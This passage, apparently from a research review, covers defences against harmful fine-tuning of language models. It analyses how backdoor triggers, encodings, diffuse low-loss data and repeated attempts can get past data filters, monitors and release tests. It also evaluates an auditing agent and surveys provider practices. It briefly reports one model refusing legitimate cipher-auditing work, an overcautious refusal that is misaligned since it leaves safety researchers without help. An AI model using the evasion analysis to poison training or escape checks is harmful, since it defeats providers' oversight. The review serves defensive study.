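| Dual-Reference SFT | Mixed examples | ASR 1.3% to 75.4% | – | – |
| Lisa | 5% to 20% harmful | HS 14.5 to 39.1 | – | – |
| SafeGrad | 5% to 25% harmful | HS 3.3 to 4.4 | – | – |
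| Safety Anchor | Harmful data, a backdoor | HS 4.7 to 5.7 | – | – |

Only the attack on Llama Guard 2 is fully adaptive, in the sense that the researchers used the defence itself to produce the data. The other four attacks each made a fixed change that might be expected to make the defence less effective.

GradShield, BDS and Antibody are the three defences that choose or weight whole examples by their likely effect on the model and report the lowest scores. None was tested against an attacker who searched for data to defeat it. GradShield's tests came closest, but Hu and colleagues changed only the openings of the harmful answers and didn't use GradShield's score to select data. In the BDS paper, Hu and colleagues let the attacker choose the content and share of the harmful data, but none of the attacks exploited the weighting rule. In Antibody's main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues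 varied the task, model, harmful share, number of epochs and learning rate, but always used ordinary harmful data.

The fixed changes made the Granite Guardian filter and Constrained SFT almost useless, but had little effect on GradShield or on scoring along the answer. The filter and scoring along the answer use the same guard model, so how a provider uses a classifier can matter as much as how accurate it is. These tests give little evidence of what a determined attacker could do with many attempts.

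### Harmful data with an ordinary score

A filter or weighting method has to turn each example into a number, and it relies on harmful examples getting worse numbers than benign ones. An adaptive attacker looks for exceptions. What counts as an exception depends on the defence:

| Defence | What it assumes about harmful examples |
|---|---|
| Guard-model filter | Their text looks harmful |
| SAFT | Their activations lie far from the average |
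| GradShield | Training on them makes the original model favour "Sure" over "I" |
| BDS | The model finds them harder to predict than the other examples |
| Antibody | The model finds a refusal more probable than the customer's answer |
| SafeGrad | Their gradient opposes the gradient from the safety prompts |

The BDS paper makes the especially broad claim that harmful data tends to have a higher loss whatever strategy the attacker uses. Its static tests suggest that this holds across different subjects and styles, but they don't show that it holds for data chosen for its low loss.

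Scores that estimate an example's effect on training should be harder to evade than a content filter, because an attacker can change how a text looks without changing much of what a model learns from it. If a score measured the effect on safety perfectly, any example with a good score would be safe to train on by itself. To get a harmful example past the score, an attacker therefore needs one whose real effect is worse than the estimate.

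Several simplifications in GradShield contribute to that gap: it scores examples only on the original model, uses one harmful prompt, and reduces safety to two words. Keeping the prompt secret would probably not help much, because different prompts give very similar scores. This similarity makes the defence more reliable, but it also means an attacker could estimate the scores without knowing the provider's prompt. However, an outsider may not have a good substitute for a leading hosted model.

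### Harm spread over many examples

Even a perfectly accurate score for each example can fail as a defence if the provider only checks that each example is below a threshold. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, call this a diffuse threat, in which each step is acceptable by itself but the steps together lead to an unacceptable result.

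GradShield's safety measure, the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure", shows how this could happen. Suppose it starts at 4.5, so "I" is about 90 times as probable as "Sure". If each example lowers it by 0.01, a drop small enough to pass the threshold, 500 examples would lower it by about 5, to −0.5. "Sure" would then be about 1.6 times as probable as "I", although no single example would have looked dangerous. This calculation assumes that the effects add up, which is a rough approximation for such a large change.

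GradShield's threshold rule might not help against an attacker who knows the defence. If the scores form a single bell curve, the rule removes examples that score more than two standard deviations above the mean, about 2.3% of the data. GradShield's safety test is better protection, because it would detect a model that complied with ordinary harmful requests.

BDS has a similar weakness. It lowers the weight of examples whose loss is above the weighted mean, so if the harmful examples all have losses close to that mean, their weights barely change. The defence then amounts to mixing the customer's data with safe examples. Small movements can also add up over Lisa's many phases.

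No published test has an attacker deliberately spread out the harm to defeat one of these defences. But the DataShield results on Dolly suggest that damage can be spread out even without an attacker.

### Triggers and encodings

An attacker who uses a trigger exploits a different assumption, that the prompts used to check the model resemble the prompts it will receive later. GradShield relies on this assumption for its safety test, SafeGrad for its safety gradient, and Safety Anchor for the internal states it holds in place.

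A-Reg, Constrained SFT and Safety Anchor have done well against backdoors. Dual-Reference SFT did worse, but it was tested on a harder backdoor, triggered by an ordinary maths question.

Encoding removes the readable request as well. This undermines guard models, which classify the text, and Antibody, A-Reg's classifier and Ref-Teacher's filter, which rely on a model recognising harmful prompts. A model that can't decode a request won't necessarily refuse it. Token-level defences may also fail, because a misaligned reference model that wasn't trained on the encoding may not assign the harmful tokens a higher probability than the safe model does.

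BDS might work better against encoded examples at first. Encoded text is hard to predict, so it would have a high loss and BDS would give it less weight, whether or not it was harmful. That would hurt an honest customer whose data is in an unusual format. The protection also wouldn't last if the model learned the encoding from other examples.

Halawi and colleagues (2024) used encoded data to undo a model's safety training, but when Davies and colleagues repeated the attacks on GPT-4o, monitors reading the model's conversations blocked 66% to 77% of its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, one of the models they tried, could decode the conversations and recognise them as harmful. Current models are much more capable, so simple encodings should be less of a problem than these studies suggest if the provider has a strong model read the data.

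### A general habit of compliance

Some fine-tuning data contains no harmful content in any form but makes the model more willing to do whatever it is told. This breaks the assumption that the harm is in particular examples or tokens, so a content filter has nothing to remove and a token-level method has no harmful tokens to suppress. This is probably why A-Reg did little against identity data.

GradShield handles identity data well because it measures a change in the tendency to refuse. Adding 100 safe examples to the training data also worked on identity data, with an attack success rate of 8%, but it barely helped against the most openly harmful data. A provider who tested only one of the two datasets would badly misjudge the defence of adding safe examples.

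Results on identity data can also vary a lot between runs. With Llama Guard as the filter, the standard deviation of the attack success rate over five random seeds was 25 percentage points. An attacker who can submit several jobs needs only one to succeed, so the average success rate may understate the risk.

The BDS test with identity prompts does not show how well BDS handles a dataset made up only of harmless-looking examples that encourage obedience. Hu and colleagues added such a prompt to every example but kept the usual openly harmful examples in the dataset. BDS could therefore succeed by giving those examples less weight, as it does without the prompts.

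### Why judging examples one at a time is not enough

Davies and colleagues argue that fine-tuning data can be dangerous in ways that are visible only across many examples, and that "pointwise" detectors, which judge each training example or conversation separately, can't prevent this. Similarly, one rejected job application may look fair even if the employer turns down everyone from one town, which you can see only by comparing many applications.

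Part of the argument is simple probability. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the probability that a single attack example falls into some category and the probability that a single honest example does, over all possible categories. "Flagged by this detector" is one such category, so

$$\Pr(\text{flagged}\mid\text{attack}) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{flagged}\mid\text{honest}) + \Delta$$

If a detector flags 1% of honest examples and $\Delta$ is 0.05, it can flag at most 6% of attack examples. If $\Delta$ is 0, it flags both at the same rate, so making it stricter removes equal shares of the honest and attack data. A more intelligent detector doesn't help, because the limit comes from the data.

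Davies and colleagues rely on two assumptions and an experiment to show that a harmful dataset with a small $\Delta$ exists, because the inequality alone doesn't show this. They assume that the provider allows harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to classify or translate it, and that the model has several ordinary ways to answer them. Both assumptions are realistic. OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly allowed such requests in 2024, and a company that moderates a forum needs to make them. The attack also worked when the training data contained no harmful text, so the first assumption is needed only when the customer uses the finished model.

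In the main experiment, GPT-4o models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service correctly answered 98.4% of one set of harmful multiple-choice questions and 100% of another. Pointwise monitors lowered these scores by at most 16.4 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that pointwise content checks can miss a successful attack, but it doesn't prove that every detector would. The two test sets had only 61 and 39 questions. Each question had four possible answers, so a correct choice conveys at most two bits, far less than a page of written instructions. Davies and colleagues outline an extension to free text but didn't test it, and they don't consider their attack the most practical one.

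Their definition of a normal example also favours the attacker somewhat. It requires that the request is allowed and that the original model could plausibly have given the answer, but not that real customers often upload such examples. If very few do, $\Delta$ could be large, and a provider might be willing to reject all such examples, even though this would turn away the few customers with a good reason to upload them.

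The argument can also apply to defences that use information about the whole dataset. GradShield's threshold, for example, depends on all the scores, but each score depends only on one example and the original model. If attack examples individually look like honest ones, their scores have the same distribution, and a threshold calculated from that distribution can't separate them. The argument doesn't apply to the safety test, which is run on a model trained on all the data. But the test might still miss this attack, because the attack doesn't require the model to comply with ordinary harmful requests.

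BDS and Antibody fall outside the inequality in a stricter sense, because they score each example with a model that has already learned from the others. The same example can therefore get different weights in different datasets. But neither score measures whether the examples are harmful in combination. BDS gives more weight to examples that the model predicts easily, and Davies and colleagues found that models learned their data easily. The harmful pattern might therefore keep or even gain weight, though nobody has tested BDS or Antibody on such data.

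A score must therefore respond to the harmful pattern, not just depend on the whole dataset. This requires comparing examples with each other or finding the resulting behaviour in the trained model. Davies and colleagues tested no detector that compares examples, so their results don't show how well one would work.

### An adaptive attack on earlier defences

In May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues surveyed 15 defences and identified two broad strategies: making harmful training ineffective, and making the model useless if harmful training succeeds. They then attacked six of the defences, including Booster and Vaccine, which between them covered both strategies. The attacks raised the harmful score of every one by 20.0 to 73.8 percentage points.

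The attacker in these experiments has the model's weights and controls the training, including the data, loss function and learning rate. A customer of an ordinary fine-tuning service fully controls only the data. The six defences also act before fine-tuning starts, and none filters or reweights the customer's data. Antibody is one of the 15, but the survey classifies it by its preliminary safety training, and Zloczower and colleagues did not attack it.

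The results are still relevant to a hosted service. The main attack trains the model on harmful answers and ordinary instructions together, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$$

If the loss is an average over examples, undefended SFT on a dataset with a harmful share $p$ minimises the same expression with $\lambda = p$. The usual test of a fine-tuning service therefore resembles this attack. Booster's score of 77.2 with half the data harmful is consistent with the new results. A provider that relied on Booster or Vaccine and then ran ordinary SFT would have little reason to feel safe. However, the attack used 20,000 examples, many more than most of the service experiments.

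Filtering removes terms from the harmful part of this sum, and reweighting multiplies them by smaller factors. The customer can't simply undo this. To get around the defence, an attacker would have to choose different data, which these experiments don't test.

The size of the increases is also hard to interpret. Zloczower and colleagues measured each increase from the defended model's own starting score, so Booster's relatively small increases of 20.0 to 41.6 points don't necessarily mean that its final models were the safest. Results could vary widely between runs, too. Another defence's increase on Qwen3-8B averaged 23.9 points over three runs, with a standard deviation of 28.5.

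Zloczower and colleagues argue that the defences all fail because they control the model's behaviour only near its starting point or along the path that a particular attack would take. Among defences that run during fine-tuning, this explanation applies less to SafeGrad, which recalculates its safety gradient at every step as the model changes, and to BDS, which does the same with its losses. It applies more to GradShield's score, which describes only the original model, and to the part of Antibody that prepares the model for one simulated step of harmful training.

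## Checking the dataset and the trained model as a whole

An attack can get past every defence that scores examples one at a time, but its data is still in the uploaded file and its effect in the trained model. A provider therefore has another chance to catch backdoors, encoded data and other such attacks by checking the whole dataset and the trained model after training, before the customer can use it.

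### An agent that investigates each job

Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent, a language model that investigates one fine-tuning job and gives it a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider chooses a threshold and treats any job that reaches it as malicious. The agent has several tools, which it can use in any order:

- It can view single training examples.
- It can get a summary of the whole file. Smaller models write this by checking 100 examples at a time for anything suspicious.
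- It can send the same prompt to the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers.
- It can run the HEx-PHI requests on either model, unchanged or adapted to a suspected attack, for example by adding a trigger that appears in the training data.
- It can run Python code, which is mainly useful for encoding and decoding text.

In one audit of a cipher attack, the agent viewed three training examples, worked out the cipher and sent an encoded harmful request to both the original and the fine-tuned model. The original model did not understand it, but the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same cipher, which the agent decoded. A fixed set of plain test prompts would not have revealed this behaviour.

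The researchers tested the agent on the eight attacks whose data OpenAI's moderation tool had mostly failed to flag. Two attacks train the model to comply whenever a particular system prompt is present, two use insecure code (one with a trigger), and two hide harmful text in an encoding. Another uses numbers generated by a misaligned model, and the last uses a file in which only 1% of the examples are adversarial. The five benign jobs used Alpaca, HelpSteer, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and the educational version of the insecure code.

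The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools. That makes 160 audits of malicious jobs and 100 of benign ones per set. The table shows the share of malicious audits that raised an alarm when the threshold allowed a given share of false alarms:

| Tools | No false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged HEx-PHI only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
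| Single examples only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Examples and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Examples, both models, adapted HEx-PHI | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus summaries and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The main result is that the agent, with all its tools, detected 56.2% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. This result is fragile because 1% of 100 benign audits is a single audit, and a threshold strict enough to avoid that one false alarm would have cut detection to 6.2%. Adding Python also seems to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2%, but it makes almost no difference at a 5% false-positive rate, so most of the increase probably comes from the scores of one or two benign audits. The version with adapted HEx-PHI but no summaries or Python is more stable, and catches a little under half of the attacks.

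Running several audits also helped. Ten agents audited each job using only the examples and the two models. Another agent then received their reports, investigated further and set the final score. This method detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools.

### What the agent missed

With all the tools and a 1% false-positive rate, the agent detected every attack at least some of the time. It did worst on the number sequences, where neither the data nor an ordinary conversation shows much sign of the attack. When it caught this attack, it often did so by suspecting that the repeated instruction to reply only with numbers was a jailbreak and testing the model with that instruction.

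An encoding that hides words in lines of poetry was harder to detect than the substitution cipher, because the agent had to keep track of words across a longer text. An agent that viewed only a few examples usually missed the file with 1% adversarial data, but the summaries made it possible to find.

Some of the false alarms were partly justified. The model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very usefully, and training on Alpaca can weaken safety without any attacker. Others were mistakes. For example, the agent gave the protein model high scores because it mistook the training data for false medical information. A more capable agent won't necessarily raise fewer false alarms, since it may also be better at getting harmful answers out of a harmless model.

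Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so a current agent would probably catch more attacks. The choice of model matters. With only the examples and both models, and at a 1% false-positive rate, Sonnet 4 detected 20.3% of attacks and OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6%. The researchers chose Sonnet 4 over the larger Opus 4 because Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse to work with ciphers and some dangerous topics. A provider would need to exempt its auditor from such safeguards.

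Egler and colleagues tried and failed to distract the agent with misleading data, but they expect a sophisticated attacker could succeed. They also expect the agent to miss subtler encodings and backdoors whose trigger is an ordinary topic instead of an odd phrase. Their attacks all came from earlier papers, so the 56.2% was measured only against static attacks.

### How many alarms are true

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 10 are malicious, and audits each one with all the tools. At the measured rates, it can expect:

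| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 malicious jobs | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 9,990 benign jobs | 99.9 | 9,890.1 |

Only 5.6 of about 106 alarms are true, or roughly 1 in 19. In general, if a share $\pi$ of jobs is malicious, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-positive rate is $f$, then

$$\Pr(\text{malicious}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

With $\pi = 0.001$, $d = 0.562$ and $f = 0.01$, 5.3% of alarms would be true. For half of them to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.06%. Confirming a rate that low would take several thousand audits of benign jobs, but these experiments had 100 for each set of tools.

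The real false-positive rate could easily be several times higher or lower than 1%. One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a rate of 5%, which would produce about 500 false alarms and leave only 1 alarm in 90 correct. The audits also cover only five jobs, which the researchers chose partly because they were difficult, so ordinary customer data might cause fewer false alarms.

A provider shouldn't reject jobs on this evidence alone, but it could have people look at 106 cases. An audit that uses only the examples and both models costs about $1, compared with $120 for the average fine-tuning job in the study. Auditing all 10,000 jobs this way would cost about $10,000, but at a 1% false-positive rate it would catch only two of the ten attacks. The fuller audits cost more, and using ten agents for each job costs at least ten times as much.

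### Why a backdoor can pass a release test

A release test is a simpler check in which the provider trains the model, sends it a fixed set of harmful prompts, and refuses to release it if too many answers are unsafe. GradShield uses such a test to decide whether to filter the data. The test makes no assumptions about how the attack works, so it can catch a harmful model even when every training example looked harmless.

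Its weakness is that it measures behaviour only on the prompts it contains. If a share $q$ of the test prompts contain the trigger, the harmfulness that the test measures is

$$h_{\text{test}} = (1-q)\,h_{\text{plain}} + q\,h_{\text{trigger}}$$

A test without the trigger would measure a rate of 4.2% for the backdoored model that Qi and colleagues trained, but the rate with the trigger was 63.3%. If 1 prompt in 100 contained the trigger, the test would still measure only 4.8%. Adding more prompts of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but no closer to 63.3%.

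Unchanged HEx-PHI detected 19.4% of such attacks at a 1% false-positive rate (first table), which gives a rough idea of how a release test would do against them. The auditing agent does better because the attacker usually has to put the trigger or encoding in the training data, where the agent can find it and use it in a test. A provider that uses GradShield could use the agent's verdict as well as the release test to decide whether to score the examples, so that a backdoored model's training data would be less likely to skip the filter.

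### Repairing the model instead of refusing it

A provider can also change the model after training to make it safer. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that adding random noise to a fine-tuned model's parameters made it less harmful but much worse at the customer's task. Their method, also called Panacea, looks for a more precise change. At each training step, it uses the provider's own harmful examples to find the small parameter change of size $\rho$ that would make harmful answers most improbable, $\varepsilon = \rho\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}/\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}\|$. It also trains the model so that this change has a larger effect, and adds the last $\varepsilon$ to the parameters when training ends. For Llama-2-7B on GSM8K with 10% harmful data, Panacea lowered the harmful score from 45.8 to 20.1, while accuracy rose slightly from 16.2% to 16.7%.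 Without the final addition, the score was 44.3, so nearly all of the reduction depends on that step. With half of the data harmful, the score was still 65.5 under Panacea. Doubling the size of the final change lowered the score at 10% harmful data from 20.1 to 8.3 but reduced accuracy to 15.1%, so a provider can trade some accuracy on the customer's task for more safety. Panacea more than doubled fine-tuning time, from 0.17 to 0.42 hours, and a provider has to choose it before training starts, so it can't wait to see whether a model fails the release test. The experiments used ordinary harmful data, so they don't show whether Panacea would remove a backdoor.

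### What providers do in late 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft both document checks on the customer's data and on the finished model. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, the company scans training data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. If it finds such content above a set severity, it rejects the whole job instead of dropping only the suspect examples. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if harmful answers are too frequent. Customers can't change the thresholds.

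Customers on Microsoft's service can also pause a job and use the partly trained model, but Microsoft runs the safety evaluation on that version first. Otherwise, customers could easily avoid the release test by pausing the job.

OpenAI's screening of uploaded files seems to involve more than its public moderation tool. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that the company rejected a file in which the public tool had flagged nothing, even at a very strict setting. The rejection message mentions too many violating examples and attempts to create violating outputs, so OpenAI may be judging the file as a whole. The customer insists that the data was harmless, but others on the forum could not easily check this.

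The release test has also caused false alarms. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reports that a model failed after training on a dataset that had previously passed with the same settings. A reply in the thread says that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from recurring.

OpenAI also lets customers start a new fine-tuning job from a model they have already fine-tuned. The two encoding attacks in the study by Egler and colleagues used two successive rounds of training. A provider that allows repeated fine-tuning needs to audit every file used across the rounds, because the latest file may look harmless without the others.

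Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* covers newer models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash. It describes an optional evaluation after training, in which the customer chooses what to measure, such as fluency. It doesn't mention a safety test by Google, though Google may still run one. Customers can also set the number of epochs and the learning rate multiplier. A provider that adopted Antibody, which weakens at higher learning rates, would need to limit the multiplier.

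None of these guides describes weighting examples or limiting what the examples can change in the model. As far as the companies' public documents show, commercial defences are mostly checks before and after training, and the methods researchers have developed for use during training are still used only in research.

Access to fine-tuning is also narrowing. OpenAI had already closed it to newcomers, and on 2 July 2026 it shut out organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with all fine-tuned versions of them, on 14 January 2027.

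Microsoft extended GPT-4o fine-tuning for existing customers in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026). It will allow training of GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April 2027 and use of the resulting models until 14 October 2027.

Closing a service to new users is a crude but probably effective defence, since an attacker would need an established account. It also turns away every honest new user, a far higher false-positive rate than any detector's.

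### Combining the layers

A provider would naturally want to use several of these defences together. If a first layer misses a share $m_1$ of attacks and a second misses $m_2$, the share that gets past both is

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = m_1 \cdot \Pr(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first misses})$$

The share of attacks that get past both layers equals the product of their miss rates, $m_1 m_2$, only if the layers fail independently. Llama Guard 2 missed 38% of ordinary harmful examples, and the auditing agent missed 43.8% of attacks. If these rates were comparable and the failures independent, about 17% of attacks would get past both.

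But a content filter would miss almost all of the attacks in the audits, so nearly 43.8% of them would get past both layers. The filter is still useful against openly harmful data. False alarms also add up across checks, so if an audit and a release test each wrongly flag 1% of honest jobs, together they flag up to 2%.

An adaptive attacker makes independence even less likely, because they look for a single dataset that passes every layer. Layers that rely on the same information tend to miss the same attacks. If the provider uses one guard model to screen the data and to grade answers in the release test, a kind of harm that the guard model doesn't recognise gets past both. Two release tests that use plain prompts will miss the same backdoor. It is better to combine layers that check different things, such as the text of the data, its effect on the gradients, the model's answers to prompts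 based on the data, and customers' later conversations with the model. An attacker then has to satisfy several unrelated conditions without losing the harmful effect, which should be harder, though nobody has measured how much harder for a full set of these defences.

The attacker may also get several attempts. If each attempt has a 43.8% chance of passing the audit and the attempts are independent, at least one of three will pass 82% of the time. OpenAI and Microsoft tell customers which categories of harm their model failed on. This helps honest customers fix their data, but it also helps an attacker work out what to change. Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail its checks, so those failed attempts cost the attacker little.

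A provider could close an account after its first alarm, which would bring the chance of success back down to 43.8% for an attacker who can't open another account. But at the rates in the example, the provider would close about 18 honest customers' accounts for every attacker's, so someone would need to review each alarm first.
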